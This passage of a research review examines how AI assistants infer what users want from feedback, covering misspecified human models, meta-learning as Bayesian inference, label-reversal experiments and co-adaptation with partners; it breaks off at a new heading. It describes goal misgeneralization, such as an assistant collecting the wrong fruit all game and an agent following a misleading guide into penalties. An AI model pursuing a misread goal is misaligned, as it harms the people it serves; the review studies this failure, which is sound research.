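The robot finishes the wide shape only if this is more than 1/2, which means 4b > 1 + b, or b > 1/3. Below that threshold, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it. If she places her block at the side, the robot puts its own on top and completes the tall shape. If she places hers on top, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Behaving more rationally wouldn't help her, because the calculation already assumes that she is perfectly rational. Lazarski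 and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term.

The pragmatic robot interprets a side block as a request for the wide shape and a top block as a request for the tall one. A person who knows this can get either shape, whatever the robot's prior. Signaling requires no extra moves, since each signal is also a correct move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer this as a reply to Milli and Dragan. They argue that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, and so give people more control, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. The payoffs in their game show how far the reply goes. For b = 0.2, and assuming that 20% of people really do want the wide shape, they are:

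| Pair | Person wants wide | Person wants tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Literal robot, pedagogic person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal robot, literal person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal person | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

For any b below 1/3, the averages are 2, 2(1 − b), 2(1 − b) and 1 + b, which still follow the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved. But the literal and pragmatic robots fail different people. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the less expected shape, whatever they do. The pragmatic robot fails half of the literal people who want the tall shape, and they could all avoid this by starting with the top block.

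So if users won't adapt to the robot, the literal reading gives better results on average. The pragmatic reading is better if the aim is for every user to be able to get what she wants once she has learned how. That aim probably matters more for an assistant that works with the same person for months, because that person has time to learn what the assistant responds to.

The argument for the pragmatic robot has weaknesses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test it with people, and a user who could say "wide, please" wouldn't have the problem it addresses. The code is also fragile, because it isn't clear why a pedagogic person would signal below the threshold, where a literal robot builds the tall shape whatever she does. They answer that she expects the robot to make occasional random mistakes, and that a side block makes the mistake she wants more likely.

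The value of that signal depends heavily on how noisy she thinks the literal robot is. At b = 0.2, choosing the side over the top is worth about 0.92 points to her if the robot's β is 1, but only about 0.0025 points if it is 10. In the second case, she would be 20 times as likely to choose the side as the top only if her own β were about 1,200, and no real person is that precise. In practice, the code would have to come naturally to people. It might, since someone who wanted the wide shape would also place a side block if she were working alone.

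### How large does the error have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. They measure the error in the human model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches the person's behaviour exactly and grows as the two differ more. They measure the error in the inferred goal by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of θ, the parameters that describe the goal.

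In their first theorem, Hong and colleagues prove that if actions can vary continuously, then for any set of observations and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred goal is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers but also has a fixation on a tiny range around one high number. Because the range is so narrow, her overall behaviour is close to the model's predictions. But if the robot observes only that high number, it infers that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the person's quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions the robot observed.

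Their second theorem is more encouraging. If the person and the model both meet a condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the goal. The bound also depends on a constant c, which is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on the goal. An average divergence of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02 if c is 1, and 0.2 if c is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people whose behaviour changes little with what they want, such as a user who is polite about everything.

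The condition means roughly that once a person starts to favour an action less as θ increases, they never go back to favouring it more. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, where moving up is best for values of θ from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between. Some ordinary feedback may violate it too. For example, a user might say nothing when she is delighted or has given up, but speak up when mildly dissatisfied.

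In simulations with several human biases, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the robot's model of the human led to small errors in the inferred goal. They then collected play from 10 people in the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play. As they moved the robot's human model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, the inferred goal became steadily more accurate. But pooling the play removed the differences between individuals, which had caused much of the pragmatic robot's trouble in the grid experiment.

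Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. Their analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* suggests that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object that the distance between two reward functions is weak evidence of whether it is safe to pursue one in place of the other. Two reward functions with tiny values can be very close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders, while multiplying a reward function by a thousand gives a distant one with the same rankings. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all behaviours the same way, and derive exact conditions for the error to stay below a given limit.

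Their distance suits this purpose better, since an assistant does harm by preferring the wrong outcomes, whatever the numerical size of its error. But their result describes what can happen across all possible rewards and behaviours, so the experiments by Hong and colleagues are still evidence that some natural human biases do much less damage than the worst case.

### Readings that point the wrong way

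Noisy rationality also assumes a particular set of options the person could have chosen. The formula turns exp(βQ) into a probability by dividing it by its sum over all the person's options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the robot has the wrong list of options. In their example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

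The experiments simulated people demonstrating routes through grids containing lava, and measured how much reward the robot lost by having the wrong list. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot's beliefs often didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. But one type had a mean loss of 2.059 and a worst case of 24.7. The two most similar types had mean losses of 0.228 and −0.001 (a negative loss means the error helped).

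In the harmful type, the best option is on the robot's list but not on the person's, and the person has other options that the robot doesn't know about. Her choice can then be the worst one on the robot's list. In one case, a person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter or had less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long walk through lava, although she wanted a short route with little lava.

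Other errors of this kind balance out when the person would choose the same thing from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is then zero, provided the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. They therefore suggest that designers lean towards assuming that people have many options. However, they drew most of their lists at random, and people's options aren't random. When they simulated one realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot's loss was 0.666.

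Politeness could limit users' options in a similar way. A lukewarm reply may be the harshest one available to a user who would never write "this is worse than before". An assistant that assumes she could have said anything will read that reply as mild approval. Assuming more options would not help, since the assistant already thinks she has an option that she doesn't.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control. When a robot treated such a person's errors as random, its conclusions about what she wanted could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further away. The robot infers that she values the small reward nearly as much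 as the large one.

In the same study, the robot often did much better once it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was still better than assuming noisy rationality. An assistant may therefore not need a precise model of each user, as long as it knows roughly what kind of communicator she is.

Biased people's preferences can be easier to infer than rational people's. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever they wanted, so a robot with a correct model of them learned almost nothing from watching. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and the others merged normally. Watching them removed about half of the robot's uncertainty about their preferences.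 By the same logic, an unusual way of giving feedback can be informative to an assistant that understands it.

Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, partly because they had no independent way to find out what real people wanted. People's answers to questions would also be behaviour that the researchers had to interpret and might misread.

### Learning the user's habits along with her wishes

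An assistant could try to learn what a user wants and how she signals it together, but her behaviour alone may not be enough. A satisfied user who grumbles and a dissatisfied user who is polite can write the same messages. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that one can't learn both a person's reward function and her way of acting on it by looking for the simplest joint explanation of a single set of data.

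*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows that a human and an assistant can learn to work together if they have more information. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the resulting reward. The paper gives efficient learning procedures for both players, with proven guarantees. It also proves two limits that apply even though the players want the same thing.

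The first limit is computational. If the human has only k possible signals, the assistant can have at most k different responses, and the pair must choose responses that serve as many of her preferences as possible. This includes, as a special case, the well-known hard problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. No efficient procedure can guarantee a long-run payoff above a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would earn, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper's procedures reach this 63% benchmark in the long run.

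The second limit applies when preferences change in response to the players. Suppose there are three possible preferences but only two signals. A fixed code can serve the two most common preferences, which make up at least two thirds of the rounds. But an adversary who sees the history of play can always pick a preference that the players have at most an even chance of communicating. The players then score at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code on average, however long they play. This is a worst case, since real users are not adversaries. The paper's guarantees apply only if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance.

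The guarantees also depend on cooperation that an ordinary user is unlikely to provide. She has to follow a procedure that plans for both players and rarely changes its code. The pair's total shortfall from the 63% benchmark then grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or as √T if they agree beforehand on how sequences of her actions will encode instructions for the assistant. Most importantly, the assistant sees the true reward after every round and can therefore find out that it has misunderstood her, but an assistant that edits cover letters can't check itself this way.

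## What meta-learning research says about learned learning procedures

An assistant that learns to interpret feedback acquires its model of humans during training, and meta-learning research can help predict what that model is likely to be. The central result of this research is that a network trained across many tasks learns to behave as if it were applying Bayes' rule, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior.

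### Why training across tasks leads to Bayesian inference

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the general argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, and coin flips can illustrate it. In each training episode, researchers pick a coin with some bias and show a network its flips one at a time, without revealing the bias. Before each flip, the network gives a probability for heads. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up.

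The network has the same input in every episode that opens with heads, heads, tails, so it must make the same prediction. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is the fraction of these episodes in which heads comes next. Coins that lean towards heads produce this opening more often than coins that lean towards tails, so they make up a larger share of these episodes, and Bayes' rule gives exactly that share. A network that minimizes its penalty therefore predicts what a Bayesian would, although nobody programmed the rule into it.

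If every bias is equally common in training, the best prediction after those three flips is 0.60. If instead half of the training coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the best prediction is 0.82. A network trained on this second set of coins will never settle on 0.5 for a fair coin, however many flips it sees, because its training included only two kinds of coin. It will predict 0.82 again whenever there has been one more head than tails.

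In general, if θ is whatever stays hidden during an episode, the trained network approximates

P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

where the sum runs over the values of θ that occurred in training, and their frequencies there serve as the prior P(θ). The argument applies to any network that can keep track of the relevant past. A recurrent network keeps a summary in its memory, while a transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look back at the whole sequence. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes the same division of labour in transformers, which learn the family of possible sources and the prior during training and then infer the particular source from the prompt. A network that acts for reward learns to choose well on average under the same beliefs.

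For an assistant, the hidden θ includes both the user's goal g and her signalling habit h:

P(g, h | signals) ∝ P(g, h) × P(signals | g, h)

The indirect user described earlier wants changes but says "fine" 70% of the time. Suppose one in ten training partners had her habit and the rest spoke plainly. After ten replies from her, seven of them "fine", an ideal trained assistant would put the probability that she is satisfied at 0.88. After 200 replies in the same proportions, that probability would fall to 0.03. But if no training partner had her habit, the assistant's prior probability for the habit would be zero, and more replies would only make it surer that she is satisfied.

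Ortega and colleagues also show that the predictor's total extra penalty, compared with a predictor that knew the true θ from the start, is at most log(1/P(θ)). For a habit shared by one training partner in a thousand, that is about 6.9 over the whole interaction. For a habit that no partner had, there is no bound. The bound covers only predictions of what the user will say next, so the assistant's beliefs about what she wants may never converge. If training also included satisfied partners who said "fine" 70% of the time, the assistant could assign the right probabilities to this user's replies without ever learning whether she is satisfied.

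The same reasoning has worked for agents as well as coins. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a network learned to predict the behaviour of artificial agents after observing them briefly. It learned a prior over the agents in its training population, and for simple random agents its predictions were close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer inferring each agent's characteristics. Those agents were not trying to tell the observer anything, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes human feedback difficult to interpret.

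### How closely trained networks match the theory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained recurrent networks with exact Bayesian solutions on 14 small tasks. In ten tasks the networks predicted the next observation, and in the other four they chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. Across ten training runs per task, the networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents.

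Mikulik and colleagues also examined whether the networks computed their answers in a similar way to the ideal agents. They learned mappings in both directions between the networks' internal states and those of the ideal agents, and checked whether the translated states still gave the right outputs. The ideal agents simulated the networks well, but the reverse simulation was less accurate. The researchers suspect that the networks stored unnecessary details, such as the order of heads and tails when only the totals mattered.

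The tasks were simple and had known solutions, and the test episodes came from the same distribution as the training episodes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks can absorb a prior from training, but it didn't test what they do when that prior is wrong. In principle, a fully Bayesian agent acts as if its prior were right. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as acting in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". An assistant of this kind would ask what "fine" meant only if its trained beliefs made the answer seem useful, and an assistant that had met only plain speakers would see little reason to ask. In basic decision-making experiments, the paper modified the training so that agents became sensitive to their own lack of knowledge.

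Real networks may also depart from the Bayesian ideal on inputs unlike any in training. Ortega and colleagues note that their behaviour on such inputs depends on how they happen to generalize. An assistant could therefore do better or worse with an unfamiliar user than the theory predicts.

Language models follow Bayesian inference less exactly than the small networks do. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asked language-model agents for probabilities as evidence came in and compared their answers with a correct Bayesian calculation. Without step-by-step reasoning, the agents' probabilities diverged substantially from the correct ones after only a few pieces of evidence. In a version of Twenty Questions, every model did substantially better with its reasoning mode on. A current assistant that reasons before it answers might therefore work out that a user's "fine" is unusual when it would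 miss this in a quick reply, although Twenty Questions is a much clearer inference problem than interpreting a polite user.

### Learners that ignore the evidence

Some meta-learners do well in training without learning to adapt. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) calls this the memorization problem. One of the paper's tasks was to judge how far an object in a picture was rotated from its standard orientation. Each object came with example pictures that revealed its standard orientation. But training used only 50 objects, so a network could store each one's standard orientation in its weights and ignore the examples. It then failed on new objects, for which it needed the examples.

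In the orientation task, one standard method had a mean squared error of 8.48 on 15 new objects. Adding a penalty for storing task information in the weights reduced the error to 2.89. Another test required networks to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing one example of each. When every character had kept the same label throughout training, a second standard method identified only 7.8% of new characters correctly, compared with 83.3% with the penalty and 5% for guessing. In the orientation task, the networks that memorized had lower training error than those that used the examples, so a developer who judged by training error would have picked the networks that memorized.

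Yin and colleagues also imagine a system that should adapt its prescription suggestions to each patient's medical history. If it can recognize the patients in its training data, it can learn what worked for each of them and ignore the histories. It would look highly accurate in training but fail to adapt to new patients.

The cover letter assistant has a subtler problem, because it does use its user's feedback. What it may ignore is evidence about what her feedback means. If every training partner says "fine" for the same reason, the assistant can store that meaning in its weights and has no incentive to work it out afresh for each person. Yin and colleagues didn't test this partial form of memorization, but the incentive is the same. The usual way to prevent memorization in image tasks is to shuffle the labels between tasks, so that only the examples reveal what each label means. Shuffling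 what people mean by "fine" is harder, since real training partners bring their own habits. (Researchers have tried training with many different partners, which is a related idea.)

### How many tasks are enough?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needed before it could handle new ones. Each task was to predict a number y from eight input numbers x, where y = w·x plus noise. The transformer was not given the weights w, but it saw up to 16 worked examples. Training used a fixed pool of weight vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and the tests drew new ones from the same distribution.

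The researchers compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first assumes that the true w is one of those in the training pool and averages them, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal for the whole distribution. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like the second.

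From about 1,000 tasks up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, more training data on the same tasks made the transformer less like ridge regression. Above the threshold, more data on them made it more like ridge regression and so better at new tasks. If this result carries over, collecting more feedback from the same few partners could make an assistant more specialized to them.

This complicates the Bayesian argument. Above the threshold, the transformer acted as if its prior included tasks it had never seen, and it did slightly worse on its training tasks than a perfect memorizer would. Training can therefore produce a prior broader than the list of training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing many tasks takes a complicated network, whereas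 a general rule is equally simple however many tasks there are. Their model of this tradeoff predicted transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly in three kinds of task.

It also explains why some networks learn the general rule first and lose it later. At intermediate task diversity, the networks handled new tasks well at first but became memorizers with further training. A test early in training could therefore be misleading about the final system. Recent work has begun to explain the mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the circuit for the general rule takes about the same time to form whatever the number of tasks, but memorization slows down as tasks are added. Separately, a network's limited capacity restricts how many distinct tasks it can store and retrieve. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*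 (2026) likewise finds that error on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

The threshold can't be read as a number of annotators. It roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of inputs, and it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer. They also say it isn't clear how to divide language into tasks and count them. More importantly, their new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones. Ten thousand annotators who all say "fine" when they are satisfied provide many examples of people's wishes but only one example of what "fine" means. The number of different signalling habits is probably what matters here, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

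### When labels mean something else

The closest analogue to a user with unusual signals is a set of experiments that changed the meaning of labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) showed language models examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative", and then asked them to label new texts. The researchers scored the answers by the labels' ordinary meaning, so a model that fully adopted the reversed meaning would score close to zero, while one that ignored the examples would keep its usual score.

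With 16 examples per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the example labels were reversed, which means it mostly adopted the new meaning. Small models barely changed their answers. Large models also learned well when the labels were replaced with meaningless ones, such as "foo" and "bar".

Training models to follow instructions made them better at learning meaningless labels, with a gain of 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model in Google's PaLM family, but worse at accepting reversed ones. When labels were reversed, ordinary PaLM models matched the original labels as little as 31% of the time, which shows they were following the reversal, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. This is discouraging for users like the one who says "fine", because she is using a familiar word in a way that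 conflicts with what the assistant already believes about it, rather than teaching it a new one.

These models are now very old, and later results are mixed. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that larger models, including those trained for chat, were more easily influenced by reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, transformers or not, could learn reversed labels in tasks about the text in the prompt.

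*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models can't learn reversed labels. In its two sentiment tests, the models' answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, about what guessing would give. The "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, which the paper emphasizes more, means little because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and no answer can match both when there are only two labels.

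Stronger models can learn new meanings. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested four models at or near the frontier on an image-labelling task. All four learned an arbitrary new set of labels, with accuracies between 0.50 and 0.89 after eight examples. But with the ordinary labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 0.88 with no examples to 0.12 with four, and then partly recovered. A model that can learn new labels may therefore still use examples badly when it already knows what the labels mean.

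Repetition can also mislead a model. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave models examples that all or nearly all had the same label, regardless of what the examples said. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 42% of test questions correctly when seven of eight examples had that label, and none when all eight did. One explanation is Bayesian, since eight identical labels are good evidence that the right answer is always the same. A user who says "fine" to everything gives an assistant similarly uniform evidence, but the danger there is that the assistant will assume she means it.

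Telling a model that a word has a new meaning can be very effective. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), researchers told a model that "letter" meant "mouse" and asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while the probability of the normal completion fell from 18% to 2%. A user could similarly explain that her "fine" is often a complaint, though the people who most need to explain this may be the least likely to do so.

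The experiments with reversed labels all make the inference easier than it would be for an assistant. A model that sees a glowing review marked "negative" can compare the label with the review's text and infer that the labels are reversed. When a user says "fine" about an edited letter, the assistant can't check the word against her true opinion, because that opinion is what it has to infer. It gets something like a labelled example only when another signal reveals her opinion, for instance if she says "fine" and then restores the old paragraph where the assistant can see it.

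However, a large language model, unlike the networks that predicted coin flips or fitted lines, has been trained on dialogue in which "fine" means "not fine", so its prior should give some weight to the possibility that a user is indirect. By the Bayesian argument, even if that weight is small, enough evidence can lead the model to conclude that she is indirect, provided that her behaviour differs from that of a satisfied user who speaks plainly. It is not yet known whether later training on a narrower group of partners preserves that prior.

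Language models can also react to feedback in ways that aren't well described as inference about what it means. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models a numerical score after each attempt at a task, and found that their answers improved as the record of attempts and scores grew. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small agents that became more likely to repeat an action after seeing it fail. The paper measures the effect as

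G = log P(action | before) − log P(action | after the failure is on record)

A negative G means the record of failure made the action more likely. Recording the failure also puts the action in the prompt, where the model can copy it, and this tendency to copy can affect the model's choice more than the information that the action failed. A user would see this as misread feedback, but a more accurate model of how she gives feedback wouldn't fix it.

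### Which goal wins when several fit

The Bayesian account does little to predict which of several equally good explanations a network will settle on, such as reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice in 298 agents that learned to find objects in small mazes. Each target had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession. They then put the agents in 276 new settings, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

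The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more popular choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, even though an agent trained on red crosses could have earned the same reward by looking for either feature. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

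Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level, and the more noticeable features receive more of the increase. In an invented example, shape receives 80% of any increase, colour receives 20%, and the level is 1. Features in the full model can also affect one another.

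| Feature | After training on blue crosses | After further training on red crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Blue | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Red | 0 | 0.04 |

At the start of the second stage, a red cross is already worth 0.80 because of its shape, so only 0.20 remains to be learned, and red receives just 0.04. If the agent had trained on red crosses alone, red would have received 0.20. By the end of the stage, the agent values a blue cross at 1.16 and a red one at 1, so it prefers the target from its earlier training. Brown and Young's full model, fitted to agents with one stage of training, successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The order of the stages mattered less overall than this example suggests, because a version of the model that ignored order did nearly as well.

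If assistants learn in a similar way, a simple reading of "fine" could prevent them from learning a better one. Once reading "fine" as "satisfied" explains nearly all the training feedback, little error remains from which to learn that the meaning depends on the speaker. But early learning also persisted in the mazes, and a language model is first trained on text by people with many different signalling habits, which could help it keep a more flexible reading. The maze experiments don't show which effect would be stronger, because all the agents had the same network design, each pipeline ran with a single random seed, and the rewards came from objects rather than people.

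## Agents trained with artificial partners and then given new ones

An assistant that learned from one partner may do badly with another because it has the new partner's goal wrong, or because it knows the goal but still gets in the partner's way. Most experiments report little more than a total score, which doesn't distinguish these two causes. The most direct evidence found so far comes from a small 2019 experiment that does distinguish them.

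### The fruit game

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of agents to collect fruit on a grid of 25 squares. In each game the target was either lemons or plums. The pair gained a point for every piece of the target fruit and lost a point for every piece of the other, whichever agent picked it up. One agent, the principal, knew the target. The other, the assistant, had to infer it quickly from the principal's movements because a game lasted only ten steps.

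Training was a form of meta-learning, so within a game the assistant could learn the target only by using its memory. (In a related game with coloured shapes, an assistant without a memory never collected anything.)

Woodward and colleagues trained ten such pairs separately. Ten people unfamiliar with the research then took over the principal's role, each working with one of the assistants. After practicing, each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone.

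| Players | Total score | Principal's share | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pair | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person and assistant, all games | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Person and assistant, without the wrong-fruit games | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Trained principal alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

People scored significantly higher with an assistant than without one, so what the assistants had learned from an artificial partner was mostly useful with people too. But in 12% of the games, the assistant collected the wrong fruit from start to finish. In the other games, people and assistants did as well as the trained pairs.

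If the assistants had merely coordinated badly with people, they would have lost points in most games, for example by blocking someone's path or heading for the same lemon. Instead, nearly all of the loss came from the games in which the assistant had the wrong target. The published averages imply a rough score x for those games:

4.2 = 0.88 × 4.7 + 0.12 × x, so x ≈ 0.5

The same calculation for the assistant's share alone gives about −3 points per game, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from −2 to −4. So the assistant was still competent in those games, but it gathered about three pieces of fruit that its partner didn't want. Assistants raised the average score by 0.4, but a misled assistant was far worse than none, since people scored 3.8 on their own.

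This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization well. The reward in training was correct, the assistant could still collect either fruit, and its behaviour in these games was consistent with the wrong goal. It also seems to have misread its partner. An assistant that ignored its partner and guessed would have chosen the wrong fruit about half the time.

The evidence is thin, however. Twelve percent of 200 games is only 24 games, and Woodward and colleagues don't report whether these were spread across the ten pairs or came mostly from one or two. They also picked out these games by their result, and removing the worst games from any set raises its average. They didn't do the same for the trained pairs, although an average of 4.6 suggests that those pairs had few such games. Some participants may also have stepped on the wrong fruit by accident, sending a misleading signal that might have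 fooled even an agent that interpreted people perfectly.

### Private codes

Woodward and colleagues attribute the wrong-fruit games to *co-adaptation*, in which two agents trained together settle on habits that work between them but not with others. They saw clearer signs of it in another of their games. Each pair tended to open with a step in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. A partner from another run could therefore mislead an assistant that relies on its partner's opening step.

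Some of the habits that emerged would be hard for a person to guess. In one version, every step the principal took lowered the pair's score by 0.4 points, so the principal moved very little and the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In one recorded game, the assistant inferred the target from its partner's stillness, but a person might stay still because she is thinking.

In another version, the assistant could ask whether a nearby object was worth collecting by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal stepped towards the object only if it was. If the assistant appeared late in the game, the principal didn't respond. A person who didn't know this code, and so didn't move, would have answered "no" without meaning to.

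Woodward and colleagues tested only the fruit game with people. That was probably an easy case, since someone who wants lemons will usually walk towards lemons whether or not anyone is watching. The 12% may therefore understate how badly a more arbitrary code would transfer. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a population of partners to make arbitrary codes less likely.

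### When both players know the goal

Co-adaptation also causes problems when agents don't have to infer the goal. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Both players know that the aim is to serve as much soup as possible. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents, and others trained with a program that imitated human play.

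The first group did very well with partners of their own kind and much worse with a second program that imitated different human players. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is a particular danger in cooperative games. An opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent in a competitive game, but in a cooperative game the agent may choose a plan that scores 8 if its partner does what the agent expects and 1 if the partner doesn't.

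With 60 real people, the pattern was the same but weaker. The agent trained with imitated human play did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The agents trained with copies of themselves behaved rigidly. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited there for a person who was busy filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people who didn't until the people gave way.

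Carroll and colleagues think the effect was weaker with real people partly because people learned each agent's habits and worked around them. In the same way, a user who adapts to an assistant can raise its score even if its understanding hasn't improved. The researchers also consider whether training with imitated human play helped because that play is erratic and exposed agents to more situations, rather than because it resembles real people. They think this is unlikely, since agents trained with a population had the same trouble, but they don't rule it out.

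The Overcooked results are good evidence that agents learn expectations specific to their training partners, but not that agents misread wishes, because nobody's wishes were in doubt. Later work comes closer to testing for misreading by giving partners different preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes many extra moves. An agent whose training partners all made onion soup spoils her plan. The agent could be indifferent to her preference rather than misreading it, because it had no reason in training to find out which soup its partner wanted.

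*Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person, has a similar result on a larger scale. The robot trained with the five simulated people who cared most about speed, and then met 625 new ones. It did significantly worse with the new people, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to their preferences. The gap was much smaller when the robot trained with more people or more typical ones. But the new people differed in what they wanted, so the result doesn't show how the robot would handle familiar wishes expressed in a new way. Overcooked is still in use, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play it with six kinds of agent.

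### A guide who is always wrong

Shah and colleagues' main example of goal misgeneralization, the agent that followed a bad guide into repeated penalties, coped well with one kind of new partner and badly with another. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes how it was made. The agent moves through a hilly landscape with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. With five spheres there are 24 possible cycles, and only the correct one and its reverse are rewarded, so a guess is right one time in twelve. The agent always earns a point for the first sphere, then gains a point for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one.

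In training, a guide scripted with the correct order was often present but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the guide and to remember the route after the guide had gone. It also followed people and continued on the demonstrated route after they left, even though human routes were clearly different from the scripted ones. People took a few seconds to get their bearings and didn't repeat exactly the same path on each lap.

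Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a guide that always went to a wrong sphere next. Across 100 trials, the agent kept following the guide and scored far lower on average than an agent moving at random, which would usually end with 0 or 1.

The agent handled a change in the guide's style but not a change in what the guide's route meant. It succeeded with a human guide, who moved differently from the scripted one but whose route still showed the right order. It failed with the bad guide, which moved in a familiar way along a route that showed the wrong order. A user who says "fine" when she wants changes presents an assistant with the second problem, and its success with people who have unusual accents, vocabulary or typing habits would be little evidence of how it will treat her.

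The comparison is imperfect, because the guide isn't a user with wishes and the agent may have learned only to imitate. But the agent kept following the guide even though it could see its own penalties, which the letter-editing assistant could not.

### Which assistants transfer

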